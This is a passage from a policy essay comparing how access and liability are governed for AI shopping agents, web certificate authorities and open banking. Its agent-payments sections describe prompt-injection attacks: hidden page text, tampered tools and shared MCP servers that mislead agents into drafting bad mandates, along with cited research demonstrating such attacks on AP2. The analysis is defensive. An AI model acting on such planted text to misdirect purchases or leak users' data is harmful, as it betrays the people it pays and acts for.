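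AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example order for a $199 pair of limited-edition trainers. If Ana wanted her agent to buy them as soon as they went on sale, it would work like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the trainers it may buy and the shops it may use. The payment mandate sets a budget and says which card to charge.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no AI model behind it, shows Ana both mandates. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the software signs them. They name the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. The checkout mandate in the example expires after an hour.
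3. Ana leaves. The agent finds the trainers, and the shop sends back a signed offer that states the item, the price and the returns policy.
4. The agent fills in "closed" mandates for this exact purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a fingerprint of the shop's offer, a short code that would change if anyone altered the offer.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to Ana's digital wallet. The wallet checks that the purchase is within her limits and obtains a payment token for it, possibly from the card network.
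6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop compares them with its offer and with Ana's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which the parties can keep as evidence for any dispute.

If Ana is present when the agent finds the trainers, she signs the closed mandates herself and the process is simpler.

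This permission is much narrower than an OAuth scope because it can specify the item, the shop and the price. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also requires ordinary code to do all the checking. It assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and tries to limit what the agent can spend. Text hidden in a product page might still persuade the agent to choose the worse of two permitted shops, but it should not be able to make the agent spend $900.

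The safeguard against an agent using the same open mandate at two shops at once is weaker than the others. The specification forbids this but makes the shopping agent's own software responsible for preventing it. Wallets and networks may reject a second purchase, but they don't have to.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that Ana approved a mandate, but not that the mandate reflected what she wanted. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks for all eight high-risk threats.

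Many of the attacks happen before anyone signs. A false product description or a tampered tool can lead the agent to draft a bad mandate, which Ana then approves because it looks reasonable. The danger is greater if the buyer's agent and the shop's agent get information from the same MCP server, since an attacker who controls that server can mislead both. Marketplaces cause a different problem, because Ana may approve a purchase from one she knows when the goods come from a seller she has never heard of.

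*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for faults in four protocols themselves, using Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of permitted steps that lead to a result the protocol should prevent. The search produced 40 new findings, ten of them in AP2. In one of the AP2 findings, Google's code checks a merchant's identity by comparing ID numbers, but if an ID is missing, it compares the name and website instead. A different merchant that gives the same name and website then passes as the one Ana allowed.

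Jiang and colleagues did not show that these faults affect live payments, and other checks might catch some of them. Most of the faults have simple fixes, such as making the ID compulsory. Ana's approval of a misleading mandate has no such fix, because every signature in that case is genuine.

### The other schemes and who lets agents in

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now names Meta as a co-developer. The AI company's app records the user's approval and requests a payment token limited to one shop, one checkout, a maximum amount and a short period. ACP does not depend on a mandate signed by the user, so the shop has to trust that the AI company really did ask. ACP is simpler than AP2, but it gives the shop less evidence of its own if the customer later denies the purchase.

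Jiang and colleagues found five new problems in ACP. The ordinary version requires an identifier on each order so that a repeated request does not count as a second purchase. But the version for MCP makes the identifier optional, so a retry after a lost reply could charge the customer twice.

Anyone can implement the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), but according to its site, shops may accept or decline transactions agent by agent, and each AI platform decides which shops to list. Shops have to apply to sell through ChatGPT. OpenAI changed course on its first shopping feature, Instant Checkout, soon after launching it in 2025 (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026), and the open specification didn't protect shops that had built for that feature.

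On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, initially for American subscribers to its Pro plan. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, which creates a record of it. The card network issues a token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number. Requiring approval for every purchase is safer than a standing permission, but it prevents the agent from buying anything while the user is asleep.

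The wallet does not require any shop to let the agent use its site. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asks websites to avoid blocking agents by accident, and asks payment companies to recognise legitimate purchases by agents. Amazon, which blocks agents deliberately, could continue to do so.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds a signature to an agent's web requests, much as Web Bot Auth does, so that a shop can tell which agent sent them. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* points out that AP2 does not identify agents this way, because a mandate connects an agent's key to a user without establishing who made the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them special payment tokens. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, an AP2-compatible signed record of what the user authorised.

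| Scheme | Who writes the rules | Who admits agents | Who admits shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google at first, now working groups at the FIDO Alliance | Each wallet, shop or processor, by deciding whose signatures to trust | Ana can name permitted shops; the rest depends on the shopping protocol |
| ACP | OpenAI, Stripe and Meta | Each shop | Each AI company |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Visa vouches for agents, and each shop decides | Acquirers, as for any card payment |
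| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Mastercard | Acquirers, as for any card payment |
| ChatGPT Wallet | OpenAI and the card networks | OpenAI, for its own agents | Acquirers; the shop's website must also let the agent in |

The FIDO Alliance is an industry body best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Google gave it the AP2 protocol in April 2026 to keep the protocol "open, platform-agnostic, and community-led", according to a Google executive quoted in PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Nawrocki (2026) observes in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation also keeps Google deeply involved. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group on payments, according to the FIDO Alliance. They know a great deal about card fraud, but they also have an interest in a standard that keeps agents paying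 by card.

AP2 relies on the shopping protocol around it to handle shops' decisions about which agents to trust. Google designed AP2 to fit the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers catalogues and checkout. In an April 2026 copy of that protocol's rules, Google and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, each had four of the twelve votes on its technical council (UCP). Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council on 24 April, according to PPC Land's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe join UCP Tech Council* (2026), so the split of votes may have changed.

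The law firm FBT Gibbons argues that the most important restrictions may not look like refusals. A network can tell an agent's maker that the agent is welcome but must use the network's credentials. Each such condition may be reasonable, yet "trust infrastructure still decides who gets through". A shop never gets to accept an agent if the network has declined to give the agent a token. None of these schemes lets a rejected developer appeal to anyone independent.

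### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

AP2's specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope, so it does not determine who pays. According to its documentation, the card network is expected to use the mandates as evidence. According to PayPal, part of the mandate is sent with the payment request so that Ana's bank and the network can see that an agent is involved. The existing card rules then apply, and they fit some mistakes much better than others.

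If the agent pays $240 when Ana's limit was $200, the wallet and the shop's side should both have refused the payment. The records would show this, so there is a strong case for making one of the two parties bear the loss. If planted text sends the agent to a dishonest seller that never ships the trainers, Ana can dispute the charge as she would for any other undelivered order. If the seller has vanished, the acquirer that admitted it has to cover the charge.

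Ana is in a weaker position if the agent buys the wrong colour within her limits. She authorised the purchase, so she would have to rely on the shop's returns policy. OpenAI promises that purchases through its wallet keep the card's existing protections "for eligible disputes". Its example is a defective item, and it is unclear whether a poor choice by the agent would qualify.

A user is worst off if an attacker misled her agent before she signed the mandate. The mandate would then be evidence against her, although she may have had no way to notice the attack. American debit card rules could make her position worse. A cardholder who gives someone else her card is generally responsible for what that person spends, even if it goes beyond what they agreed, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. It is unclear whether this rule covers software.

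Card rules bind banks and acquirers, and through them shops, but a company that only supplies the AI agent may have no duty under those rules to refund anyone. Yet that company chose the model, built the defences against prompt injection and can see when the same attack hits many users. A card network could require the company to accept liability before issuing payment tokens for its agents.

### Did liability do more than the choice of operator?

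Two comparisons suggest that it did, at least for fraud. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American banks had to refund a customer who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong. British banks could often insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer to prove otherwise. The security researcher Ross Anderson found that British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, despite spending more on security. Banks ran the machines in both countries, so who operated them does not explain the difference.

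In the other case, the rule changed under the same operator. Until October 2015, American card issuers usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. Visa, Mastercard and other networks then moved the loss to whichever side, issuer or shop, had not adopted chip cards, which are much harder to copy. This gave shops that had put off buying new terminals a reason to buy them. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at American merchants that had started accepting chip cards. The chip made the fraud harder, but it had existed for years before the rule changed, and many American shops had not adopted it.

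That figure comes from Visa and leaves out the fraud that criminals shifted to online purchases, where a chip doesn't help. The rules make online shops pay for fraud unless they use 3-D Secure, but many American shops have avoided it for fear that the extra step would drive customers away. Accepting some fraud to keep more sales is reasonable when the shop bears the losses from both fraud and missed sales.

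The choice of operator seems to have affected prices more than fraud. UPI and Pix cost shops far less than credit cards, but criminals still trick people into sending money through them. In 2021, Brazil's central bank created a process for returning stolen Pix payments, but victims have recovered only a small share of their losses, mainly because thieves empty the receiving accounts within minutes. Since 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most victims of similar scams, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives the receiving bank a new reason to refuse accounts to criminals.

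Whoever operates a system usually has a large say in who pays for its failures, so the two questions are linked. Visa could impose the chip rule because every bank and shop on its network had agreed to follow its rules. The same power let the networks leave shops with most of the losses from online fraud while banks collected interchange fees.

Liability also works only if someone can measure the loss and reverse it. A bank can refund $199, but it cannot take back a copy of Ana's diary that a hijacked agent has sent to a stranger, and nobody can say what that copy was worth. For agents that spend money, making their developers pay for hijacked purchases would probably improve security more than moving the broker from one company to another. It would also favour OpenAI and Google over a small developer that could not survive a month of large losses, unless the developer could buy insurance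 at a reasonable price.

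## Certificate authorities and the browser makers who police them

The web's certificate system protects things that a refund can't restore, such as passwords and private messages, and it has no equivalent of the chargeback. Instead, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep lists of trusted issuers, and a company that issues false certificates risks being removed from them and losing most of its business as a result.

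### What a certificate proves

When Ana opens her bank's website, an attacker who controls the network she is using could send her to an imitation. Her browser can detect this by checking the site's certificate, a signed statement that ties a domain name, such as bank.example, to a public key. The company that signs it is a certificate authority, or issuer.

*Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of certificate. The most basic shows only that whoever requested the certificate controlled the domain. The other two also identify the organisation behind the site, one after lighter checks and the other after heavier ones. None of them shows that the site's operator is honest, so a fraudster who registers bank-login.example can get a valid certificate for it.

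Ana's browser checks the bank's certificate like this:

1. The bank's server sends its certificate, usually with one or more intermediate certificates, and proves that it holds the matching private key.
2. The browser checks that the certificate names the site Ana asked for and has not expired.
3. It uses the key in the intermediate certificate to check the signature on the bank's certificate. It then checks the intermediate certificate against the one above it, and so on up the chain.
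4. The chain has to end at a root certificate that is already on Ana's device. Nobody vouches for the root. The maker of the browser or operating system has simply decided to trust it.
5. If any check fails, the browser shows Ana a warning.

Each browser maker draws up its own list of trusted roots, called a root store. In 2023 Apple's had 172 roots and Microsoft's had 251, according to Srivastava and colleagues.

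The system is weak because almost any trusted issuer can sign a certificate for any domain. However careful the issuer Ana's bank uses, her browser will still accept a false certificate for the bank from the least careful issuer it trusts. A site can publish a list of the issuers it uses, and honest issuers have to respect that list, but an intruder inside an issuer can ignore it. *F-PKI* (2021) proposes letting a browser trust some issuers more than others for particular domains, so that a certificate from a less trusted issuer could not override one from a more trusted issuer.

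### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the security company Fox-IT's report on DigiNotar's collapse. An intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held its certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more.

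One of the certificates covered every address ending in google.com. Attackers used it to pose as Google to people in Iran, whose browsers accepted it as genuine. Requests to check that certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them Iranian. The attackers could have read the victims' email and collected their passwords.

DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, when its staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with its office records. It revoked the false certificates it found, hired a security firm and believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed the Google certificate. On 28 August a Gmail user posted on a Google support forum that Chrome was showing a certificate warning. Google had built an extra check into Chrome that covered its own sites but not most others, so Chrome rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted.

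The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally kept on the same machines. As a result, nobody could tell which certificates were genuine. The Dutch government stopped trusting DigiNotar on 3 September and took over its operations. Most browser makers had already removed the company or did so soon after. A court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. DigiNotar had passed several periodic audits, as Srivastava and colleagues point out.

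### Certificate Transparency, step by step

DigiNotar's false certificates stayed hidden because only DigiNotar kept a record of what it issued. Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs:

1. Before it issues a certificate for Ana's bank, the issuer sends a draft to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to publish the entry, typically within 24 hours.
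3. The issuer includes these promises in the finished certificate.
4. Ana's browser rejects the certificate unless it comes with promises from enough logs that the browser maker recognises.
5. Each log computes a short fingerprint of every entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one remains. Altering or deleting an old entry would change the final fingerprint, so anyone who kept an earlier one could catch the log rewriting its history.
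6. The bank, or a monitoring service that it uses, searches the logs for certificates that it never requested.

The pairing in step 5 also makes the logs easy to check. Confirming that a log of a billion entries contains a particular certificate takes only about 30 fingerprints, because each round of pairing halves the number of fingerprints.

The logs soon proved useful. In September 2015 Google used them to discover that Symantec, then the largest issuer, had created a certificate for google.com during a test without Google's permission. But logging a false certificate doesn't prevent its use. An attacker may use one for hours before anybody notices, and the owner of a small site may never check the logs.

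### Who writes the rules

Issuers and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, whose *Bylaws* describe it as a voluntary gathering with no corporate status. In 2023 its voting members were 55 issuers and 11 browser makers. Website owners and users have no vote. To pass, a ballot needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers (CA/Browser Forum, 2019).

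On paper, then, issuers can block a rule they dislike. They voted one down in September 2019, when Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 27 months to about 13. Shorter lives limit how long a bad certificate can do harm, but they make more work for issuers' customers. All seven browser makers that voted supported the proposal, but only 35% of the issuers did, so it failed. Apple then announced that its software would enforce the limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed. Their browsers would have rejected any longer certificates that issuers kept selling.

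Issuers have been more compliant since. In April 2025 they voted on a proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47 (Clint Wilson of Apple, *Voting Period Begins*, 2025). CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining. One abstainer, the Taiwanese issuer TWCA, worried that sites unable to automate their renewals might give up encryption, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. Much-improved automation probably persuaded some issuers, but they also knew that browser makers had imposed the previous cut after issuers voted it down.

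Browser makers can add rules without a vote. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) limits each issuer to two roots from September 2027 and requires that roots used for website certificates be used for nothing else. The Spanish issuer Firmaprofesional broke the second rule. According to its incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), Google notified the company on 10 July 2026 that Chrome would reject certificates it issued after 30 September. None of the seven intermediate certificates that broke the rule had ever been used to issue a website certificate. Firmaprofesional had ignored requests for comment on the rule and chose not to seek an exemption. It now issues website certificates through DigiCert, a much larger American company.

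Google does sometimes listen to issuers. According to its *Moving Forward, Together*, it first proposed removing roots after seven years, then extended this to 15 after hearing from them. But Google is the stronger party and can choose whether to consult issuers, so they have much less protection than a vote would give them.

### Symantec and Entrust lose their place

Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says that Symantec let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security deficiencies at those organisations. Google put the number of improper certificates at 30,000 or more. Symantec admitted to 127 and, CircleID (2017) reported, strongly objected to Google's action.

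Entrust lost the trust of browser makers without a dramatic breach. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla asked Entrust for a report, invited public comment on it, and then reached the same conclusion. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) explains that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had made in 2020 and broken.

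| | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|
| Main ground | Poor oversight of outside organisations that could issue certificates | Repeated compliance failures and unkept commitments |
| Notice from Google | About 15 months from the agreed plan to full removal | About four and a half months |
| Existing certificates | Stopped working in Chrome in two stages | Kept working until they expired |
| Independent appeal | None | None |
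| What happened to the business | Symantec sold it to DigiCert | Entrust became a reseller, then sold its customer contracts to Sectigo |

Symantec got more time because removing it would have been more disruptive. In 2015 its certificates made up over 30% of the valid certificates on the web, and blocking them overnight would have caused Chrome to show warnings on a great many sites. A very large issuer can therefore misbehave for longer than a small one.

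Browser makers used a gentler method with Entrust, rejecting only certificates issued after a set date. Google takes each certificate's issue date from the public logs, so an issuer cannot backdate it. Companies could also choose to keep trusting Entrust on their own machines. The method works less well outside browsers. Contributors to *Sectigo acquires Entrust business*, a discussion Rowley (2025) started, noted that Alpine Linux and the download tool curl reuse Mozilla's list but cannot apply its cut-off dates, so their users had to trust Entrust completely or not at all.

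In 2025 Google removed the Taiwanese issuer Chunghwa Telecom and the Hungarian issuer Netlock from Chrome's list of trusted certificate authorities, and a security executive quoted by Information Security Buzz complained that it had not properly explained why. Google's policy gave neither company an independent appeal, because it reserves decisions about the list to Google's "sole discretion". Google has explained that the leaders of Chrome and Firefox settle disputes over their own lists, though Mozilla at least debates its decisions in public. An issuer removed from Chrome could still turn to a court or a competition authority, but its customers would probably have left before either ruled.

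### Has Google abused its position?

Google has both issued certificates and judged issuers since it set up Google Trust Services in 2017. In *Google Trust Services Root Inclusion Request*, Thayer (2018) opened a public discussion of whether Mozilla should accept four of Google's roots. Jake Weisz objected that Google was already "judge, jury, and executioner" and would now profit whenever it ruled against another issuer. Thayer, who ran the process for Mozilla, replied that most websites would not risk losing even 1% of their visitors, so Mozilla's refusal to trust an issuer still mattered. Rowley, who then worked for DigiCert, said that he had not found Google unreasonable but that the fear was legitimate.

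Another participant defended Google by arguing that Chrome mostly used the lists in Windows and Apple's systems, so Google could not admit its own certificate authority. That defence no longer holds, because Google launched Chrome's own root programme in 2022 and Chrome now uses its own list on most platforms, though not on iPhones.

There is little evidence of actual abuse. Symantec's and Entrust's business went mainly to the issuers DigiCert, Sectigo and SSL.com, and Google had published its reasons in both cases. Mozilla, which does not sell certificates, agreed about Entrust. The financial temptation is also small, since the whole commercial certificate market was worth $160 million in 2023, according to one estimate cited by Srivastava and colleagues. Amazon has far more than that to lose in advertising revenue from shopping agents.

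There are better grounds for worrying about leniency. *Google Trust Services*, a complaint by agwa-bugs on Mozilla's public tracker, lists repeated failures by Google's issuer to answer incident reports on time, including one question that had gone unanswered for seven months. Late replies are much less serious than Entrust's record, so the complaint doesn't prove a double standard. But outsiders could make the comparison only because Mozilla requires every issuer to report its failures publicly. Google's rules may also help its own business even if it never removes an issuer unfairly. Short-lived certificates favour issuers that automate everything, as Google Trust Services does. They also improve security, so the advantage alone is weak evidence of Google's motive.

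### Let's Encrypt and the price of a certificate

Certificates once commonly cost tens or hundreds of dollars a year, so many small sites did without encryption. Let's Encrypt, a project of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015. Software on the website requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random value to publish at a set address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the value there, whoever made the request controls the domain. The check takes seconds and needs no staff.

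Older devices lack a new issuer's root certificate, which might have kept Let's Encrypt's certificates from being widely accepted for years. IdenTrust, an established issuer, solved this by signing Let's Encrypt's certificates with its own trusted key.

By January 2023, Let's Encrypt accounted for 62% of the certificates in Srivastava and colleagues' random sample of 487,476 web addresses. The share of pages that Firefox loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 40% in late 2015 to more than 80% by 2020. Let's Encrypt deserves much of the credit, but Google also pushed sites to encrypt by ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in search and labelling unencrypted ones "Not secure".

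Let's Encrypt, which has no shareholders, thus did more for small websites than competition among commercial issuers had done. It still has to meet the same browser makers' conditions as every other issuer. In 2026 it reported itself for missing a Chrome deadline to add a sentence to its policy documents, according to aaron (2026). Its success also means that a long failure at this one non-profit could leave a large part of the web without valid certificates.

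### Article 45 and the attempt to overrule browsers

The EU tried to take part of the decision away from browser makers. In June 2021 the European Commission proposed a revision of eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services. Under Article 45, browsers would have to recognise qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which name a site's legal owner, and show that name to users. QWACs come from issuers that a national authority supervises and puts on an official list.

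By autumn 2023 the negotiators' text also barred browser makers from imposing security requirements beyond the EU's own. More than 500 security researchers eventually signed an open letter against it. They argued that any member state could approve an issuer and browser makers could not then remove it without the state's permission. A government that controlled such an issuer could produce false certificates for any website and read the traffic of people anywhere in the EU.

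The EU replied that QWACs were for identifying a site's owner, and that browser makers would remain free to decide how to encrypt traffic. Supporters added that a handful of mostly American companies should not decide alone whom Europeans trust online. They had a point about accountability, and ordinary certificates do nothing to expose an impostor site such as bank-login.example. But browsers used to display company names prominently for the most thoroughly checked certificates, and Google and Mozilla stopped in 2019 after research found that users hardly noticed the names.

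The researchers had the better argument about removal. The Dutch government had supervised DigiNotar, and auditors had approved it. Governments can also be attackers. Srivastava and colleagues note that in 2019 Kazakhstan made citizens install a government root certificate on their devices, which is the kind of access the researchers feared.

The final text, Regulation 2024/1183, took effect in May 2024 and made concessions on both points. Its recitals confirm that browser makers may protect connections with whatever technology they think best. A new Article 45a lets them act against a certificate if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. They must explain their action in writing to the Commission, the national supervisor, the issuer and the certificate's holder. The supervisor then investigates and, unless it withdraws the certificate's qualified status,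 asks the browser maker to reverse the action.

This gives a European issuer the independent hearing that Symantec and Entrust never had, and still lets the browser maker act first in an emergency. The grounds for acting are the weak point, because Entrust's years of missed commitments might not count as a breach or a loss of integrity, even though browser makers reasonably saw them as a warning.

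The European standards body ETSI has specified a two-certificate design. The website keeps an ordinary certificate for its encrypted connection and publishes a separate QWAC that refers to it. The browser applies its own rules to the ordinary certificate and uses the EU's list only for the owner's name. A corrupt QWAC issuer could mislead Ana about who owns a site, but it could not read her traffic. ETSI also specifies the older design, in which one certificate does both jobs. In that design, protecting her traffic from a corrupt issuer depends on browsers still applying their own checks to the connection.

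### What could carry over to agents

The cheap, automatic part of this system is the easiest to apply to agents. An agent's maker can prove control of a web address just as a website's owner does, and the signed requests that Cloudflare checks already work on this principle. A non-profit could issue such identities free, so a small developer would not need a large platform's approval to get one.

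Certifying that an agent is safe differs from certifying control of a domain, which a machine can check. An agent's resistance to prompt injection depends on the model, its tools and the attacks that people have invented so far. As with Google's certification scheme for assistants on Android, a certificate would go out of date whenever the developer replaced the model. Short-lived certificates would help, as they do for websites, but only if retesting is cheap enough to repeat every few weeks or after each major change.

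A public log is also worth copying, although it would catch fewer problems. Certificate Transparency works because Ana's bank knows which certificates it requested and can recognise a false one at once. Nobody knows how an agent will behave with that much certainty. A log of agent certificates could still show who certified each agent, which tests it passed and which version the certifier tested. If one certifier's agents kept leaking data, outsiders could notice the pattern. A rejected developer could also see whether a competitor had passed with worse results.

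Agents would have to be removed faster than certificate issuers usually are. Existing Entrust certificates could safely keep working because each one still identified the right website. An agent that has begun sending its users' email to strangers needs to lose access immediately, even if thousands of people rely on it, so its users would need another agent they could switch to that day. Websites that left Entrust could move to any of dozens of other issuers without their visitors noticing. Ana could not replace her agent so easily, because of the lock-in that Moure and colleagues describe.

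## Open banking, where the law requires access

Open banking lets customers authorize an outside company to read their bank data or start payments for them. Since January 2018, British banks have had to give access to any company that the customer approves and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, has licensed. Open banking is the closest precedent for the regulator-specified model, because each bank still runs its own authorization server but does not choose whom the server admits. Google, by contrast, can remove a certificate issuer from Chrome at its own discretion.

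### What replaced the shared password

Suppose Ana wants a budgeting app that adds up her spending across several accounts. Ten years ago she would have given the app her bank username and password, and it would have logged in as her and copied the figures from the bank's website. This practice, called screen scraping, gave banks much the same problem that Comet gives Amazon, because the app looked like an ordinary customer.

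Banks had good reason to dislike scraping, but their objections also protected them from competition. German banks' standard terms barred customers from entering their PINs and one-time codes on outside payment services. In 2016 Germany's competition authority ruled the terms illegal. It found that they were not a necessary part of a consistent security policy and that they obstructed rivals of giropay, the banks' own online payment scheme.

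Under the British rules, Ana's app now gets access like this:

1. The app's maker registers with the FCA. It has to explain how it will protect customers' data, and it needs insurance against claims. A company that also wants to start payments needs a fuller authorisation and some capital of its own.
2. The company enrols in a central directory and obtains a certificate, which lets a bank's software check that it is dealing with a licensed company.
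3. The app tells Ana which data it wants and why, and she agrees.
4. The app sends her to her own bank, as in any OAuth grant. She proves who she is there, perhaps with a fingerprint, and picks the accounts to share.
5. The bank issues an access token tied to the company's certificate, a protection against theft that MCP's maintainers have yet to finish, and the app uses it to fetch her transactions.
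6. Every 90 days the app has to ask Ana whether she wants to continue. If she doesn't confirm, it has to stop collecting data.
7. Ana can withdraw her permission sooner, in the app or at her bank, and the bank then stops honouring the token. The app may still hold data that it has already copied. If the FCA cancels the company's registration, the company loses its right of access at every bank.

Permission to pay is narrower still. For a single payment, the bank shows Ana the payee and the amount, and her approval covers nothing else. A newer option, the variable recurring payment, lets her set limits in advance, such as £50 a payment and £200 a month. The company can then start payments while she is away, and the bank enforces the limits. An AI agent could use that kind of permission much more safely than Gmail's sending scope. But the largest banks have been required to offer it free only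 for transfers between a customer's own accounts. For other uses, such as paying an energy bill, they can negotiate a price.

A bank can still refuse a licensed company on security grounds, but it needs objective evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access and has to report the refusal to the FCA. Amazon and Cloudflare don't have to report their refusals to anyone. If someone makes an unauthorised payment from Ana's account through an outside company, the bank refunds her first, without her having to work out who was to blame, and then recovers the money from the company if it was at fault.

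### The body that nine banks paid for

The FCA licenses the companies, but the common interface came from a competition case. According to Baker's *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* (2022), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating retail banking in November 2014 and concluded in August 2016 that the older and larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. In February 2017 it ordered the nine largest banks to set up and fund the Open Banking Implementation Entity, which would write common standards and publish them free of charge.

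The order limited the banks' control over the body they funded. They proposed its budget and governance, but the CMA had to approve both. An Implementation Trustee consulted the banks and others about the standards and then set them, subject to the CMA's approval. The nine banks therefore could not vote down a rule they disliked, unlike the certificate issuers, which did so in 2019.

But giving the trustee so much power caused another problem. In 2020 a whistleblower complained to the CMA, which commissioned an independent investigation. White (2021) reported the findings, based on 61 interviews, in *Investigation of Open Banking Limited*. The body had started as a short-term project staffed entirely by contractors. The investigators examined, among other things, how it handled senior staff who were also directors of companies with potentially competing interests. Contractors generally declared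 such conflicts, but managers gave them no specific guidance on what to do next. White concluded, "Too much power was vested in too few people". The body had also failed to investigate allegations of bullying and discrimination properly, according to the CMA's *Update on Open Banking*. PYMNTS reported that the trustee resigned.

White found that neither the CMA nor the nine banks had governed the body effectively. The banks paid for it but had limited authority over it. The CMA had the authority, but Baker found that it assigned too few staff and did not properly review the strategic risks until mid-2020. This was a failure of supervision. It doesn't prove that the banks had captured the body, but the investigation doesn't rule that out either, because White made no finding on whether the banks had complied with the order.

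The interface worked. By May 2022 open banking had over 5 million users, and the directory listed more than 300 companies. The number of users passed 10 million in July 2024 and reached about 15 million a year later, though these counts can include the same person more than once. The banks' interfaces were often slow or unavailable in 2018, but average availability later rose above 99%. Availability of 99% still allows about seven hours of downtime a month, which matters much more to a shop that takes payments this way than to a budgeting app. The implementation body published performance figures for each bank, so outsiders could see whose interface was failing. The European Commission reduced this kind of outside scrutiny when it cut the public versions of Google's Android reports.

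Baker found that the CMA had underestimated both the cost of the project and the time it would take. The original timetable was two years, but the last of the nine banks did not finish the required work until 2024. The CMA's order was also a poor permanent arrangement, because nine banks paid for standards that the whole industry used. Since 2022, regulators have been planning a successor body with wider funding. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government replace the order with lasting rules under the FCA. Banks and payment companies have also set up the UK Payments Initiative to run variable recurring payments beyond the free uses, so part of the system is moving from regulators' orders to commercial contracts.

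### A right of access without a common interface

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which also applied in Britain before Brexit, has required banks to give licensed companies access to customers' accounts since 2018. Its detailed security rules took effect in September 2019. A company can identify itself to a bank with a QWAC, the kind of certificate at issue in the Article 45 dispute. This use is much less controversial because the certificate only has to establish which licensed company is connecting to the bank.

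The directive did not prescribe a single interface. Most banks adopted a specification from an industry group, the Berlin Group, but many French banks used another and Polish banks a third. Banks that followed the same specification also chose different options within it. A small developer with a legal right to access thousands of banks still had to build and maintain many connections, much as developers of AI applications did before MCP.

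Aggregators solved this problem by maintaining those connections and selling access to them, which made them intermediaries that the law had not required. Mastercard bought the Danish aggregator Aiia in 2021, and Visa bought the Swedish aggregator Tink in 2022. Payments made directly from bank accounts could take business from cards, so the card networks now own intermediaries for a payment method that competes with their own. The acquisitions are not evidence of abuse, but a common interface would have left small developers less dependent on aggregators.

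Regulators also had to stop banks from deliberately offering a bad interface. Banks wanted to ban screen scraping, but the companies that used it feared that banks would then have no reason to keep the new interfaces working. The EU compromised by letting companies use the customer's login page when the interface fails, provided that they identify themselves. A company can presume failure if five requests in a row go unanswered for 30 seconds. A bank is exempt from offering this fallback if it convinces its national regulator that its interface is reliable, so banks that dislike scraping have a reason to maintain the interface.

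The EU's open banking law did not prevent every obstacle to access. In 2020 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates national regulators, clarified that banks could not make customers prove their identity more often than necessary or make companies seeking access register a second time. Such demands had a similar effect to Apple's warning screens for outside payment links. In 2023 the Commission proposed new rules that listed forbidden obstacles and required each bank to provide a page where customers could see and withdraw their permissions. It again decided against a single interface, partly because banks had already spent so much on different ones. Negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed on the new rules in November 2025.

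### Section 1033 and the American rule that nobody enforces

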